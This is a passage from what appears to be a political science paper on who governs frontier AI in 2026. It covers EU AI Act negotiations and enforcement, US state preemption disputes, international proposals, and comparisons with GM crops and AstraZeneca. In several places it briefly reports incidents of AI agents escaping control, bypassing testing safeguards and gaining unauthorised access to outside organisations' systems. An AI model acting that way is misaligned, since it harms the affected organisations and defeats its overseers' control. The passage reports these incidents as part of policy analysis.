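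Governments had argued about these rules during the winter. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a working document of 5 March, collects comments from 21 member states on a draft of the law. Six states were clearly wary of centralising supervision.

| Government | What it argued or asked for | What the final law does |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Independent national bodies must supervise AI in policing, migration, borders and the courts | Excepts court systems and some police and border systems |
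| Netherlands | The AI Office could lack expertise and end up inspecting police or courts, and nobody could act if it declined a case | Contains the same exceptions, and makes the office explain a refusal |
| Poland | Brussels could gain access to sensitive data held by public bodies | Requires a national authority to assist when the office needs such data |
| Germany | The office should not displace specialised supervisors, for example in finance | Excepts systems that financial institutions provide |
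| Estonia | The office should be responsible only for cross-border cases | Contains no such limit |
| Ireland | On very large platforms, the office should act only if the company's home country has not | Contains no such condition |

The six governments together represent roughly 34 percent of the EU's population, and a group needs just over 35 percent to block a law in the Council. France, which could have given them enough to do so, had reserved its position while it studied the text. The other governments therefore had good reason to offer exceptions, though the working document does not show which comments led to which changes.

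Several of the objections concerned core state powers. Austria, the Netherlands and Poland worried about an EU body looking inside police forces, courts or public databases. This fits Genschel and Jachtenfuchs's finding that, in earlier integration, sensitivity about sovereignty affected the form of European authority more than its extent.

Austria also argued that an EU supervisor would be too political. It wrote that the AI Office "cannot by any stretch be construed to be independent from political functions". It wanted the Act's independence requirements for national authorities to apply to the office too, but the new article on the office's powers contains no such requirement. Austria was asking for renationalisation without de-delegation, since authority would have stayed in, or moved to, national bodies better protected from politicians than the AI Office is, and not gone to ministers.

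Spain did not object to the wider remit, but it noticed a similar problem. Under the draft, the Commission would assess whether certain high-risk systems were fit for the market and then supervise the same systems, which Spain thought could undermine the Commission's independence. The final law requires the Commission to give the assessments to outside bodies, though those bodies act on its behalf.

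None of the six asked to take back supervision of frontier models. Germany wanted the AI Office to oversee most systems from developers whose models carry systemic risk, and it agreed that central supervision of the largest platforms made sense. It objected that responsibility would depend on who had developed the underlying model rather than on how risky the system was. But the Omnibus did not change the Commission's exclusive authority over models, so governments had little reason to comment on it, and their silence is weak evidence that they are content with it.

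Some of the governments that defended national supervision were also struggling to provide it. Germany suggested extending the deadline for setting up national authorities, or having the Commission wait before taking late governments to court, and Ireland asked the other governments to consider the idea. Sweden feared that the AI Office's requests for help would leave its authorities too little time for their own work, and wanted a right to refuse some requests.

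### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission quickly began using its powers over models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August, and describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about how they assess and reduce those risks. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not tell Euractiv which companies had received them.

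In September, when a journalist asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier answered more bluntly that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents before.

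In October Virkkunen announced that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face incident and about an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed since, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

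The Commission may not be able to go much further on these incidents. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. An agent that escapes during a test might therefore fall outside the rules, unless the company was already offering the same model in the EU. In September the Commission declined to say which versions were available there, Cornelißen reports.

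Staffing is the other limit. The unit responsible for using these powers had 36 people shortly before they took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That may be enough to read documents and ask follow-up questions, but evaluating several developers' frequently updated models in depth would be much harder. Outside experts can fill part of the gap. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can also charge companies the cost of investigating them, but only after finding that they broke the rules, so it still has to hire people first.

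Three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell sent the European Council an open letter, which Uuk also summarises. They criticise the Commission for relying on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build enough capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results, and to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Their demands suggest that the Commission had not yet gone beyond asking questions.

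The evidence on national authorities is less complete. Four months after Marcelin counted only eight national contact points, the preamble to the July law still cited delays in setting up national supervision as one reason for changing the Act. Governments compared their experience of market surveillance at an AI Board meeting on 18 November, so some authorities had evidently started work by then, but this does not show how many were ready. A missing contact point matters more since the Omnibus, because a national authority needs one to send the AI Office a request.

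### Political control without renationalisation

Governments have strengthened their position on the AI Board. Under the 2024 rules, the chair rotated among member states' representatives every six months (European Commission, 2024). The Board was supposed to agree on a new way to choose its chair by January 2026, but *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that governments had failed to settle the matter in time. In November 2026 the Board endorsed an elected chair who will serve for two years.

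A chair who serves two years can learn the subject and follow an investigation from beginning to end, which was difficult in six months. This should help national governments question the Commission more effectively. But the Board still only advises and coordinates, so the change gives governments more influence over supervision without letting any of them carry it out.

National leaders also discussed AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. Their involvement fits the theory of new intergovernmentalism, which holds that heads of government prefer to steer European policy together rather than return it to national control. Such discussions cannot amend the AI Act, but they can influence the Commission's priorities and the AI Office's funding in the next budget.

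Politicians used their authority most directly when they postponed the duties on high-risk systems. The Omnibus moved the date for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and the date for systems built into regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply.

The postponement affected national authorities more than the Commission, because national authorities will enforce most of the high-risk duties, and the duties on general-purpose models kept their original timetable. For at least sixteen months, the Commission can enforce its main part of the Act while national authorities wait to enforce much of theirs. Elected politicians had intervened in the work of expert bodies, and this made the system more centralised, at least for a while.

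Politicians within the Commission seem to be taking a visible part in enforcement. Commissioner Virkkunen announced the first two rounds of questions herself, in an interview in August and at a summit in October, although a spokesperson described the third. She may be directing the specialists or only announcing their work. Majone's example of the tube manufacturers' merger suggests that one way to tell is to see whether the commissioners follow the specialists' advice when it is politically awkward. No frontier AI case has reached that stage.

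### Why the AI Office gained power

The Omnibus created a stronger common supervisor, but the dates suggest that public concern about AI did not push governments to do so. The law therefore does little to support the prediction that power moves upward when people pay attention. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, when polls suggested that few Europeans gave AI a high priority, and governments had negotiated the details by the following spring. The Hugging Face incident cannot have caused the decision either, because the presidents of the Parliament and the Council signed the law on 8 July, about two weeks before OpenAI confirmed the incident.

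Public concern may have influenced another part of the package more: a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or images of child abuse. Spain proposed a ban, and Ireland and Slovenia supported it. Finland worried that new prohibitions would delay the rest of the package. Most voters can understand the harm these images cause without technical knowledge, and governments responded with a common EU rule rather than 27 national ones. However, the working document does not describe how far public pressure influenced them.

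A second reading is that industry wanted simpler rules and got them while the public was paying little attention. The official reasons tend to support this. The European Parliament and Council cite overlapping supervision, inconsistent interpretation and a heavier burden on companies than expected, and mention consultations with stakeholders. A developer that sells one chatbot throughout Europe would rather deal with one supervisor than 27.

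This explains the postponements better than it explains the new powers. A company that only wanted less supervision would have reason to prefer national authorities, many of which were late or short of staff, to an office that can inspect its premises and remove its product from the whole EU market. Ireland, where several large American technology companies have their European headquarters, argued that the home country should keep more responsibility. Some companies may have accepted a stronger supervisor in exchange for a simpler system, but the official documents cannot show what they wanted in private.

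The shortage of national capacity probably contributed as much as either. Germany acknowledged that the new arrangement could relieve its own authorities, and Poland recognised its technical and organisational advantages, although both had reservations. Governments could hand over work they were not ready to do and keep the parts that mattered most to them. Majone expected delegation under similar conditions, when the work is technical and difficult and there is little public conflict about who should do it.

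The Omnibus is therefore poor evidence against the claim that public attention returns power to national governments, because most of the public wasn't following it. It does show that governments will still give Brussels new authority over AI when they have practical reasons to and voters do not object.

The months since July are more relevant, because by then people following AI were paying closer attention to agents that had escaped control. The Commission asked more questions and threatened stronger measures, and the signatories of the open letter wanted it to go further. We would expect this if attention made supranational institutions more responsive, as Rauh argued. But four months is short, the signatories are not typical voters, and no European country has yet suffered an AI accident that its own government could blame on the AI Office.

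## The United States, national leaders and plans for an international body

Outside the EU, governments have pooled almost no authority over frontier AI, so they have almost none to take back. Public attention there could still move decisions about AI from experts to elected leaders within a country, and it could speed up or block the creation of international bodies.

### Who decides in Washington

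Politicians have little authority to take back from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's testing body, because companies volunteer their models and the centre cannot stop a release. Its specialists still do technical work, but on subjects that elected leaders have chosen. The Trump administration inherited the centre from President Biden and changed its priorities. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House asked the centre to test frontier models for national security risks and to study Chinese models for signs of state censorship. That autumn the centre reported that the models it had tested from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones.

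President Trump has called existential risk, the idea that AI could destroy humanity, a "hoax". The centre belongs to a department whose head he can fire, so it is badly placed to contradict him in public.

When the White House acted on frontier safety, it dealt with company executives, who signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, describes an agreement based on external audits, oversight by company boards and safeguards that companies run themselves. It created no regulator but left open the possibility of later legislation. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had started the discussions and circulated language that went into the text. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

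The federal government has pressed a frontier developer much harder through military purchasing. Anthropic wanted to restrict the use of its models in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October.

Elected leaders and their appointees therefore make the main federal decisions about frontier AI. This is only weak evidence that public attention moved power away from experts, because experts had hardly any binding authority to begin with. Trump's close relations with AI executives also began well before the 2026 campaign.

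### The fight over state laws

The American dispute over who has authority to regulate AI is mostly between the federal government and the states. Under the Constitution, Congress can pass a law that overrides state laws, which is called preemption. Until it does, each state can regulate AI for itself.

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against an early attempt to restrict state AI laws. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the idea survived the defeat. In November, Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). A president can't repeal state laws, so his executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and threatened to withhold federal grants, including money for broadband. The White House said it would spare laws that protect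 children and consumers or prevent fraud.

The threats did not deter the states. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that the White House had given no sign of suing a state or withholding money, and that legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year. California and New York already had laws requiring developers of the largest models to write plans to prevent catastrophes such as a biological attack or a large-scale hack. Illinois legislators, including nearly all the Republicans, had sent their governor a bill that would also require developers to hire an independent auditor.

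The administration's framework of March 2026 also urged Congress to override state laws on developers' liability without creating a new federal agency to write rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). This would have centralised authority mainly to leave it unused. In June the White House offered to support federal laws on children's online safety, digital imitations of real people and age checks in exchange for preemption. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that free speech groups objected.

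The same month, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft law that would have overridden state AI laws for three years and written existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Leading members of both parties attacked it. One safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

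Congress did not move faster as alarm grew in the autumn. In mid-September, McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development but unlikely to do so quickly. By the end of the month, the only measure the Senate could plausibly pass before the election was a weak one on electricity costs (News From The States, *‘Dumbfounds us all’*, 2026). In early December, Congress had still not overridden state AI laws.

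Public attention in the United States therefore seems to push power down to the states as well as up to the president. However, the states are using powers they always had, and the laws in California and New York date from 2025, before AI became a campaign issue. Congress's failure to act probably explains the states' larger role as much as public pressure does. The public dispute has clearly made preemption harder, since a member of Congress who votes for it now has to explain to voters why their state should not protect them.

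### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November and will take control in January 2027. They can then investigate the administration's dealings with AI companies, bargain over agency budgets and block Trump's nominees in the Senate. Franzen sees no single Democratic position on AI, because the party's new senators come from very different states, including Kansas, Texas and Maine.

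The Democrats cannot easily legislate alone, because Trump can veto a bill and they are far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues that this should lead to light regulation aimed at a few core concerns. He writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that would welcome that result. But both sides also have something to trade, since Trump now needs Democratic votes to get the preemption he wants, and many Democrats want safety duties that require his signature.

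Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties with Europe. A federal standard would move authority from the states to the national government. If Congress also gave the testing centre a legal right to examine models, public attention would have led elected politicians to delegate to experts, the opposite of what the renationalisation argument implies. No such law had passed by early December.

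### The September call

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, a group of them published a joint appeal. It cites recent cases of AI systems that got around testing safeguards and broke into real computer systems, along with warnings from scientists and company executives. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) makes three demands:

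1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluations.
3. UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when models reach certain levels of capability.

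The third demand is the most ambitious, but the institution it proposes would have limited power. It would "convene states" when a model crossed a threshold, and governments would presumably then decide what to do. The leaders did not ask for a body that could order a company to stop. They also did not say who would make the testing in the first demand mandatory.

The 22 signatories come from 20 countries and the European Commission. They include the leaders of Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and Bahrain. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed, but only eight of the EU's 27 member states are on the list. The United States and China, home to nearly all the leading developers, did not sign.

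Trump answered more or less directly when he told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). Postfunctionalists expect this kind of appeal, although the international authority he was attacking did not exist. He does not seem to have been following a demand from voters, since Americans in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey were indifferent between national and international rules, but a president can block American participation without one.

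### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada had already made a more specific proposal. In mid-September, Prime Minister Mark Carney, a former chair of the Financial Stability Board, said a similar body for "technology stability" would make sense. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the idea with counterparts from the G20 and then the G7. Solomon said the body would evaluate AI models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

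The two descriptions do not quite match. The Financial Stability Board coordinates national authorities and reviews their work, but it doesn't examine individual banks. An AI body modeled closely on it would agree on common tests, leave national institutes to run them, and publish reviews of governments that neglected this testing. A board that tested each model itself would act more like a bank supervisor and would need its own engineers and access to unreleased models.

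Either version would be much weaker without the United States. The Financial Stability Board had the American and Chinese governments as members from the beginning, so it covered most of the world's largest banks. A technology board without the two governments would depend on American and Chinese companies volunteering their models, possibly against their governments' wishes. It would still have some influence, because it could coordinate the countries where those companies sell.

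The proposal has supporters outside Canada's government. Uuk reports that the open letter urging the European Council to enforce the AI Act fully also called on the EU to back the board. Canada's commitment has been harder to judge. When reporters asked Solomon in September whether Canada was leading the international effort, he did not claim that it was. By 3 December he said that something had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). The board therefore did not yet exist after almost three months of talks.

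### The Paris declaration

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about fifty leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, many of them by video. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents the resulting text as a joint call. The text's three main commitments are that governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, accept responsibility according to their role, and share information about incidents.

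Some of the details go further than those headings suggest. Developers promise to set up ways to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. This would cover a model that escapes during a test, which the EU's binding rules may not. Governments promise secure channels for whistleblowers. Signatories will publish evaluation results in a standard format, leaving out sensitive findings.

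Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) leaves supervision with national governments. According to the declaration, companies must comply with standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised, and those authorities oversee compliance. The signatories support more technical cooperation through the network of national testing institutes. They also promise incident reporting and early-warning systems, but they agreed only to explore whether a joint mechanism for cooperation on incidents would be useful.

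The emphasis on national authorities is odd for the signatories France, Finland and the Netherlands, because only the Commission can supervise general-purpose models in the EU, and it did not sign. The declaration cannot change EU law, and its drafters may have wanted a phrase that also suited Canada and Bahrain. Still, the September call addressed "regional organisations", and governments that wanted to strengthen supranational supervision could easily have mentioned them again in Paris.

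France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed on the day. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) reports that the text stayed open to others. The Dutch government's list also includes Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed, but Google and Meta did not. Neither the US nor China signed, though US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak. It sets no shared limit on risk, so a company could keep every promise in it and still release a model that other signatories considered too dangerous.

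Three days later, Britain and Norway agreed to share methods for testing advanced models. Their statement also covers computing infrastructure and military uses of AI. It sets out useful cooperation between experts but transfers no authority. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that it creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law. The British testing institute and its counterpart, AI Norway, would do the technical work, but each would remain answerable to its own government.

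### Talks between the United States and China

Trump rejected a global scheme but was willing to discuss AI with President Xi Jinping. After the two leaders met in September, the US government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

The US and Chinese leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said that AI should always stay under human control. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written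 statement after the talks included this agreement.

These are the only talks that include both of the governments with direct authority over most leading developers. A short agreement between them could therefore affect frontier models more than a long declaration by twenty other countries. But with an unwritten promise, nobody has a text to check behaviour against, and either president can reinterpret or drop it.

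### The EU's renewed push

The midterms encouraged the EU to try again for a global agreement. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, EU officials hoped that a weakened Trump and a voter backlash against technology companies would make an agreement more likely. Von der Leyen saw the new Congress as a possible partner for talks on worldwide rules, but did not expect quick results. Commissioner Virkkunen said the EU was working on the issue through the G7, the G20 and the UN, because incidents like the one at Hugging Face often cross borders and would probably happen again.

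Congress may be less help than EU officials hope. It can fund or investigate American participation in an international body, but the president conducts negotiations, and the Senate can approve a treaty only if he submits one. The United States also takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, which gives the White House considerable influence over the group's agenda.

### Building authority or keeping control

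The table compares who would hold power under each initiative. Two of the entries for Canada's board are based on the assumption that it follows the Financial Stability Board.

| Initiative | Who would decide | Whether it would bind | Who would run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution proposed in the September call | UN member states, when it convenes them | Not settled | Not settled |
| Technology Stability Board | Member governments, by consensus | Not settled, but its model cannot penalise members | National officials, with technical experts for the tests |
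| Paris declaration | National authorities | No | Governments and companies, with testing institutes comparing methods |
| UK–Norway statement | Each government for itself | No | Ministries, with experts exchanging methods |
| US–China talks | The two presidents | No | Governments |

On one interpretation, these are early steps towards international authority, and leaders are taking them because the public is worried. The timing is consistent with this, since within four months of the Hugging Face incident, twenty countries had proposed exploring a new institution and Canada had begun talks on a specific one. Britain signed the 2026 declaration after refusing to sign the statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Informal arrangements can also gain authority later without a treaty, as Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl found for other international organisations.

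The other interpretation is that leaders want to be seen to act while keeping control, so they prefer forums that cannot overrule them. This fits the wording better, because each text that dealt with supervising companies either named national authorities or left open who would do it. The preference is also older than the recent alarm. GIGA (2025), a study from a Hamburg research institute, found that many governments at the February 2025 summit put control over their own AI ahead of common rules. Public attention therefore can't have created the preference, though it may have given governments more reason to hold meetings about AI.

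The evidence currently favors the second interpretation, but not by much. Three months is too short to expect a treaty. Even in the euro crisis, when investors were pressing governments to act quickly, they needed more than two years to move bank supervision to the ECB. American opposition also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because a government that would gladly accept binding rules might settle for a declaration if it thought them pointless without the United States.

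It is also doubtful that ordinary voters are driving much of this. The September call mentions scientists and executives, and public attention to frontier AI in Europe was low when YouGov last measured it in detail. Leaders may be responding mainly to security advisers and the incidents.

If governments set up Canada's board, it would be the clearest test of what their leaders want. Leaders who wanted to build international authority would give the board its own staff and a secure budget, let it publish findings without permission from the government whose company it had examined, and pass national laws requiring developers to submit their models. If they only wanted to keep control, we would expect a small secretariat, decisions by consensus, and tests that companies could decline.

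What the signatories do without the United States would also help explain why their commitments aren't stronger. Canada and France could agree now to binding tests of models from their own developers, Cohere and Mistral. If they do, American opposition was probably the main obstacle, but if they keep waiting for the United States, their own reluctance is part of the explanation.

To show that public concern made the difference, researchers would need to compare countries over time. If it did, commitments should strengthen first where attention rose most, and weaken when voters lose interest. So far the comparison does not favour a simple link, because AI has become most prominent in elections in the United States, whose president most openly opposes an international body. The new Congress will show whether that opposition depends on Trump, since Democrats who campaigned on AI could ask for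 American participation in the board or leave the subject alone.

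## What national control would do to the consistency of safety rules

If EU governments took back supervision of frontier models, or if the proposed international bodies were never created, more national authorities would make decisions about the same models. Critics of national control usually warn of a patchwork, a word that covers several problems, which national control would not worsen equally.

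### Three kinds of consistency

Countries can be consistent in the rules they set, in how their authorities judge a given model, and in how well they enforce the rules. Suppose that France and Poland both forbid the release of any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. French testers might still conclude that a model crosses the line while Polish testers conclude that it doesn't. Or both might conclude that it does, but only the French authority orders the company to withdraw it. Two countries can also agree about how dangerous a model is and enforce their laws equally well, while one law forbids such models and the other only requires a warning.

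The kind of consistency at risk depends on how AI governance is renationalised. Repealing the AI Act would let the rules diverge between countries. The AI Office now has exclusive competence to supervise models. If the Act stayed but this supervision moved to 27 national authorities, the rules would remain the same, but judgements and enforcement could differ between countries. Two earlier disputes over product safety give some idea of how much that would matter.

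### GM crops and the right to opt out

The EU has already passed a law returning one product-safety decision to national governments. To sell seed for a genetically modified (GM) crop, a company needed EU-wide approval, based on a risk assessment from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). Governments rarely reached a qualified majority for or against a new crop, so applications waited for years. Several governments banned crops that the EU had approved, which they could do only by claiming a risk to health or the environment. EFSA found that the science did not justify these bans, but the Commission let them continue, according to World Grain's *19 E.U. nations opt out of GM crop cultivation*. All member states therefore had the same rules and official scientific judgement, but the rules were not enforced.

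The Commission proposed a solution in 2010, but supporters and opponents of GM crops remained deadlocked until 2014, when EU leaders agreed to return the final decision on cultivation to national governments (AFP's *15 EU nations opt to stay GMO-free* (2015)). The resulting law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015), gave governments two ways to keep a crop out. While an application was pending, a government could ask the company to exclude the country from the approval, without giving a reason. After approval, it could ban the crop on grounds such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects. EFSA continued to assess safety for the whole EU, according to a Commission presentation on the Hungarian government's website.

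By the deadline in October 2015, 19 of the 28 member states had asked to exclude all or part of their territory from existing and pending approvals. Down To Earth's *New directive provides necessary legal framework to complex issue* lists them. Belgium applied only for Wallonia, and Britain only for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Germany made an exception for research, while Denmark and Luxembourg limited their requests to four crops.

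These requests did not change what farmers grew, because none of the five countries where farmers grew GM maize opted out (AgroPages' *19 European countries restricted the cultivation of GE crops* (2015)). Most of the divergence had existed for years, and the directive made it legal. It may have protected the common part of the system, since a government could now keep out a crop its voters disliked without disputing EFSA's science. But the directive was also meant to let enthusiastic states such as Spain grow crops that the old deadlock had held up, according to The Conversation's *GM crops an uneasy truce hangs over Europe*. The 2015 count of opt-outs doesn't show whether that worked.

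An AI law could copy how the GM crop rules separate safety from other reasons for opting out. A government could then keep chatbots out of its schools on educational grounds, without having to claim that the underlying model was dangerous. But an opt-out would protect a country less well against AI than against GM maize. According to EU Monitor, countries that grow GM crops must take measures in border areas to keep them from contaminating a neighbour's fields. Similar measures could not keep out a model that anyone can download.

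### The AstraZeneca suspensions

In March 2021 national governments disagreed about the Oxford-AstraZeneca Covid vaccine, which an EU expert body, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), had recommended for approval throughout the EU. Each government ran its own vaccination campaign and could stop using the vaccine. After the EMA's recommendation, doctors began to report blood clots in people who had received it. Jain and Lorgelly (2022) report in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* that by 10 March the EMA knew of 30 cases among about 5 million people. The EMA said this rate was no higher than in the general population, and the World Health Organization also recommended continuing to use the vaccine.

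By 16 March, 17 EU member states had suspended the vaccine, including Germany, France, Italy and Spain, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*. Two days later the EMA said the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks. Most countries resumed using it after about a week, but Denmark and Norway never did. From April, 12 of the 28 countries in Jain and Lorgelly's study restricted the vaccine for younger people.

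Some of these differences came from countries' circumstances rather than their reading of the evidence. A country with few infections and plenty of other vaccines has less to lose by suspending one, so two governments can agree on the risk and still choose differently. The same would happen with AI. A government whose hospitals relied on a model would have more reason to keep it in use during an investigation than one whose hospitals did not.

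Many experts feared that the suspensions would damage confidence in vaccination. Jain and Lorgelly tested this by comparing the change in uptake in 19 countries that paused with the change in nine that did not, leaving out Denmark and Norway. In the countries that paused, the share of adults with a first dose was 0.52 percentage points lower than expected from the comparison, and the share with both doses was 1.49 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. The reported P-value for first doses (0.86) implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so a collapse in uptake seems unlikely, but the study cannot rule out a moderate fall. People in the other nine countries had also heard about the suspensions, which could hide part of the effect.

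Trust in this vaccine fell more clearly. In a YouGov poll during the suspensions, people in France, Germany, Spain and Italy were more likely to call it unsafe than safe. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* cites a 2022 study by Deiana and colleagues, who found that Italians switched to the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, particularly in regions where people had searched more for side effects online.

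The governments that paused the vaccine were also partly right. Researchers later linked it to very rare clots combined with a low platelet count. The episode suggests that a short national suspension can do little harm, and is sometimes sensible, if a common body quickly assesses whether the product is safe. The EMA took a week after opening its formal investigation, but it had data on millions of patients. An AI regulator examining a new kind of failure might have only the developer's own logs.

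### Where the rules on frontier models already differ

Frontier AI rules can be inconsistent even if national governments take back no powers. The EU and three American states have passed comparable laws, but only the EU's and California's were in force in December 2026. The table draws on AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the law; the text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and two law firms' accounts of the Illinois law, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The thresholds are numbers of operations, meaning the calculations a computer performs to train a model.

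| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | Yes | No, from 1 January 2027 | No, from 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Whom the main duties cover | Any provider of such a model in the EU | Developers with revenue above $500 million, with lighter duties for smaller ones | As in California | As in California |
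| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Power to keep a dangerous model off the market | Yes | No | No | No |

The EU deadlines for reporting incidents come from a code of practice that developers can choose to sign. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* that the code leaves the criteria for reporting unclear. Two authorities could therefore apply the same code differently, which is a reason to have a single body interpret it.

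The definition of an incident can matter more than the reporting deadline. In California, losing control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model can be reportable without an injury, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An intrusion that physically hurts nobody, like the one at Hugging Face, might fall outside the definition. It would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach in Europe, though lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers models that a company has not released. The California and New York laws are clearer on unreleased models, since both require large developers to send regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

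The laws also differ in the harm they are meant to prevent. The three states define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The EU's rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

The rules differ most on the power to stop a release. New York forbids large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers the company's owners and contacts, not the model's safety. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation because companies must disclose information but the state does not decide which models are good or bad. In September 2026 a group of senators was working on a federal bill that would let Washington block unsafe models and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington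 block unsafe models*).

CSIS reports that in June 2026 the US government used export controls to block access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, for anyone without US citizenship. Such an order gives Americans and Europeans different access to the same model, even though no regulator has judged it against a common safety standard.

### A model trained with 5×10²⁵ operations

A large American company might train a model with 5×10²⁵ operations. That is five times the EU's threshold, so in the EU the company must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. California's threshold is twice what the model used, so the state's law encourages the company to publish a safety framework for the model and report incidents but does not require either. New York and Illinois will treat the model the same way once their laws take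 effect, and Britain has no binding threshold. If the company does not offer the model in the EU, none of the laws in the table applies its frontier duties to the model.

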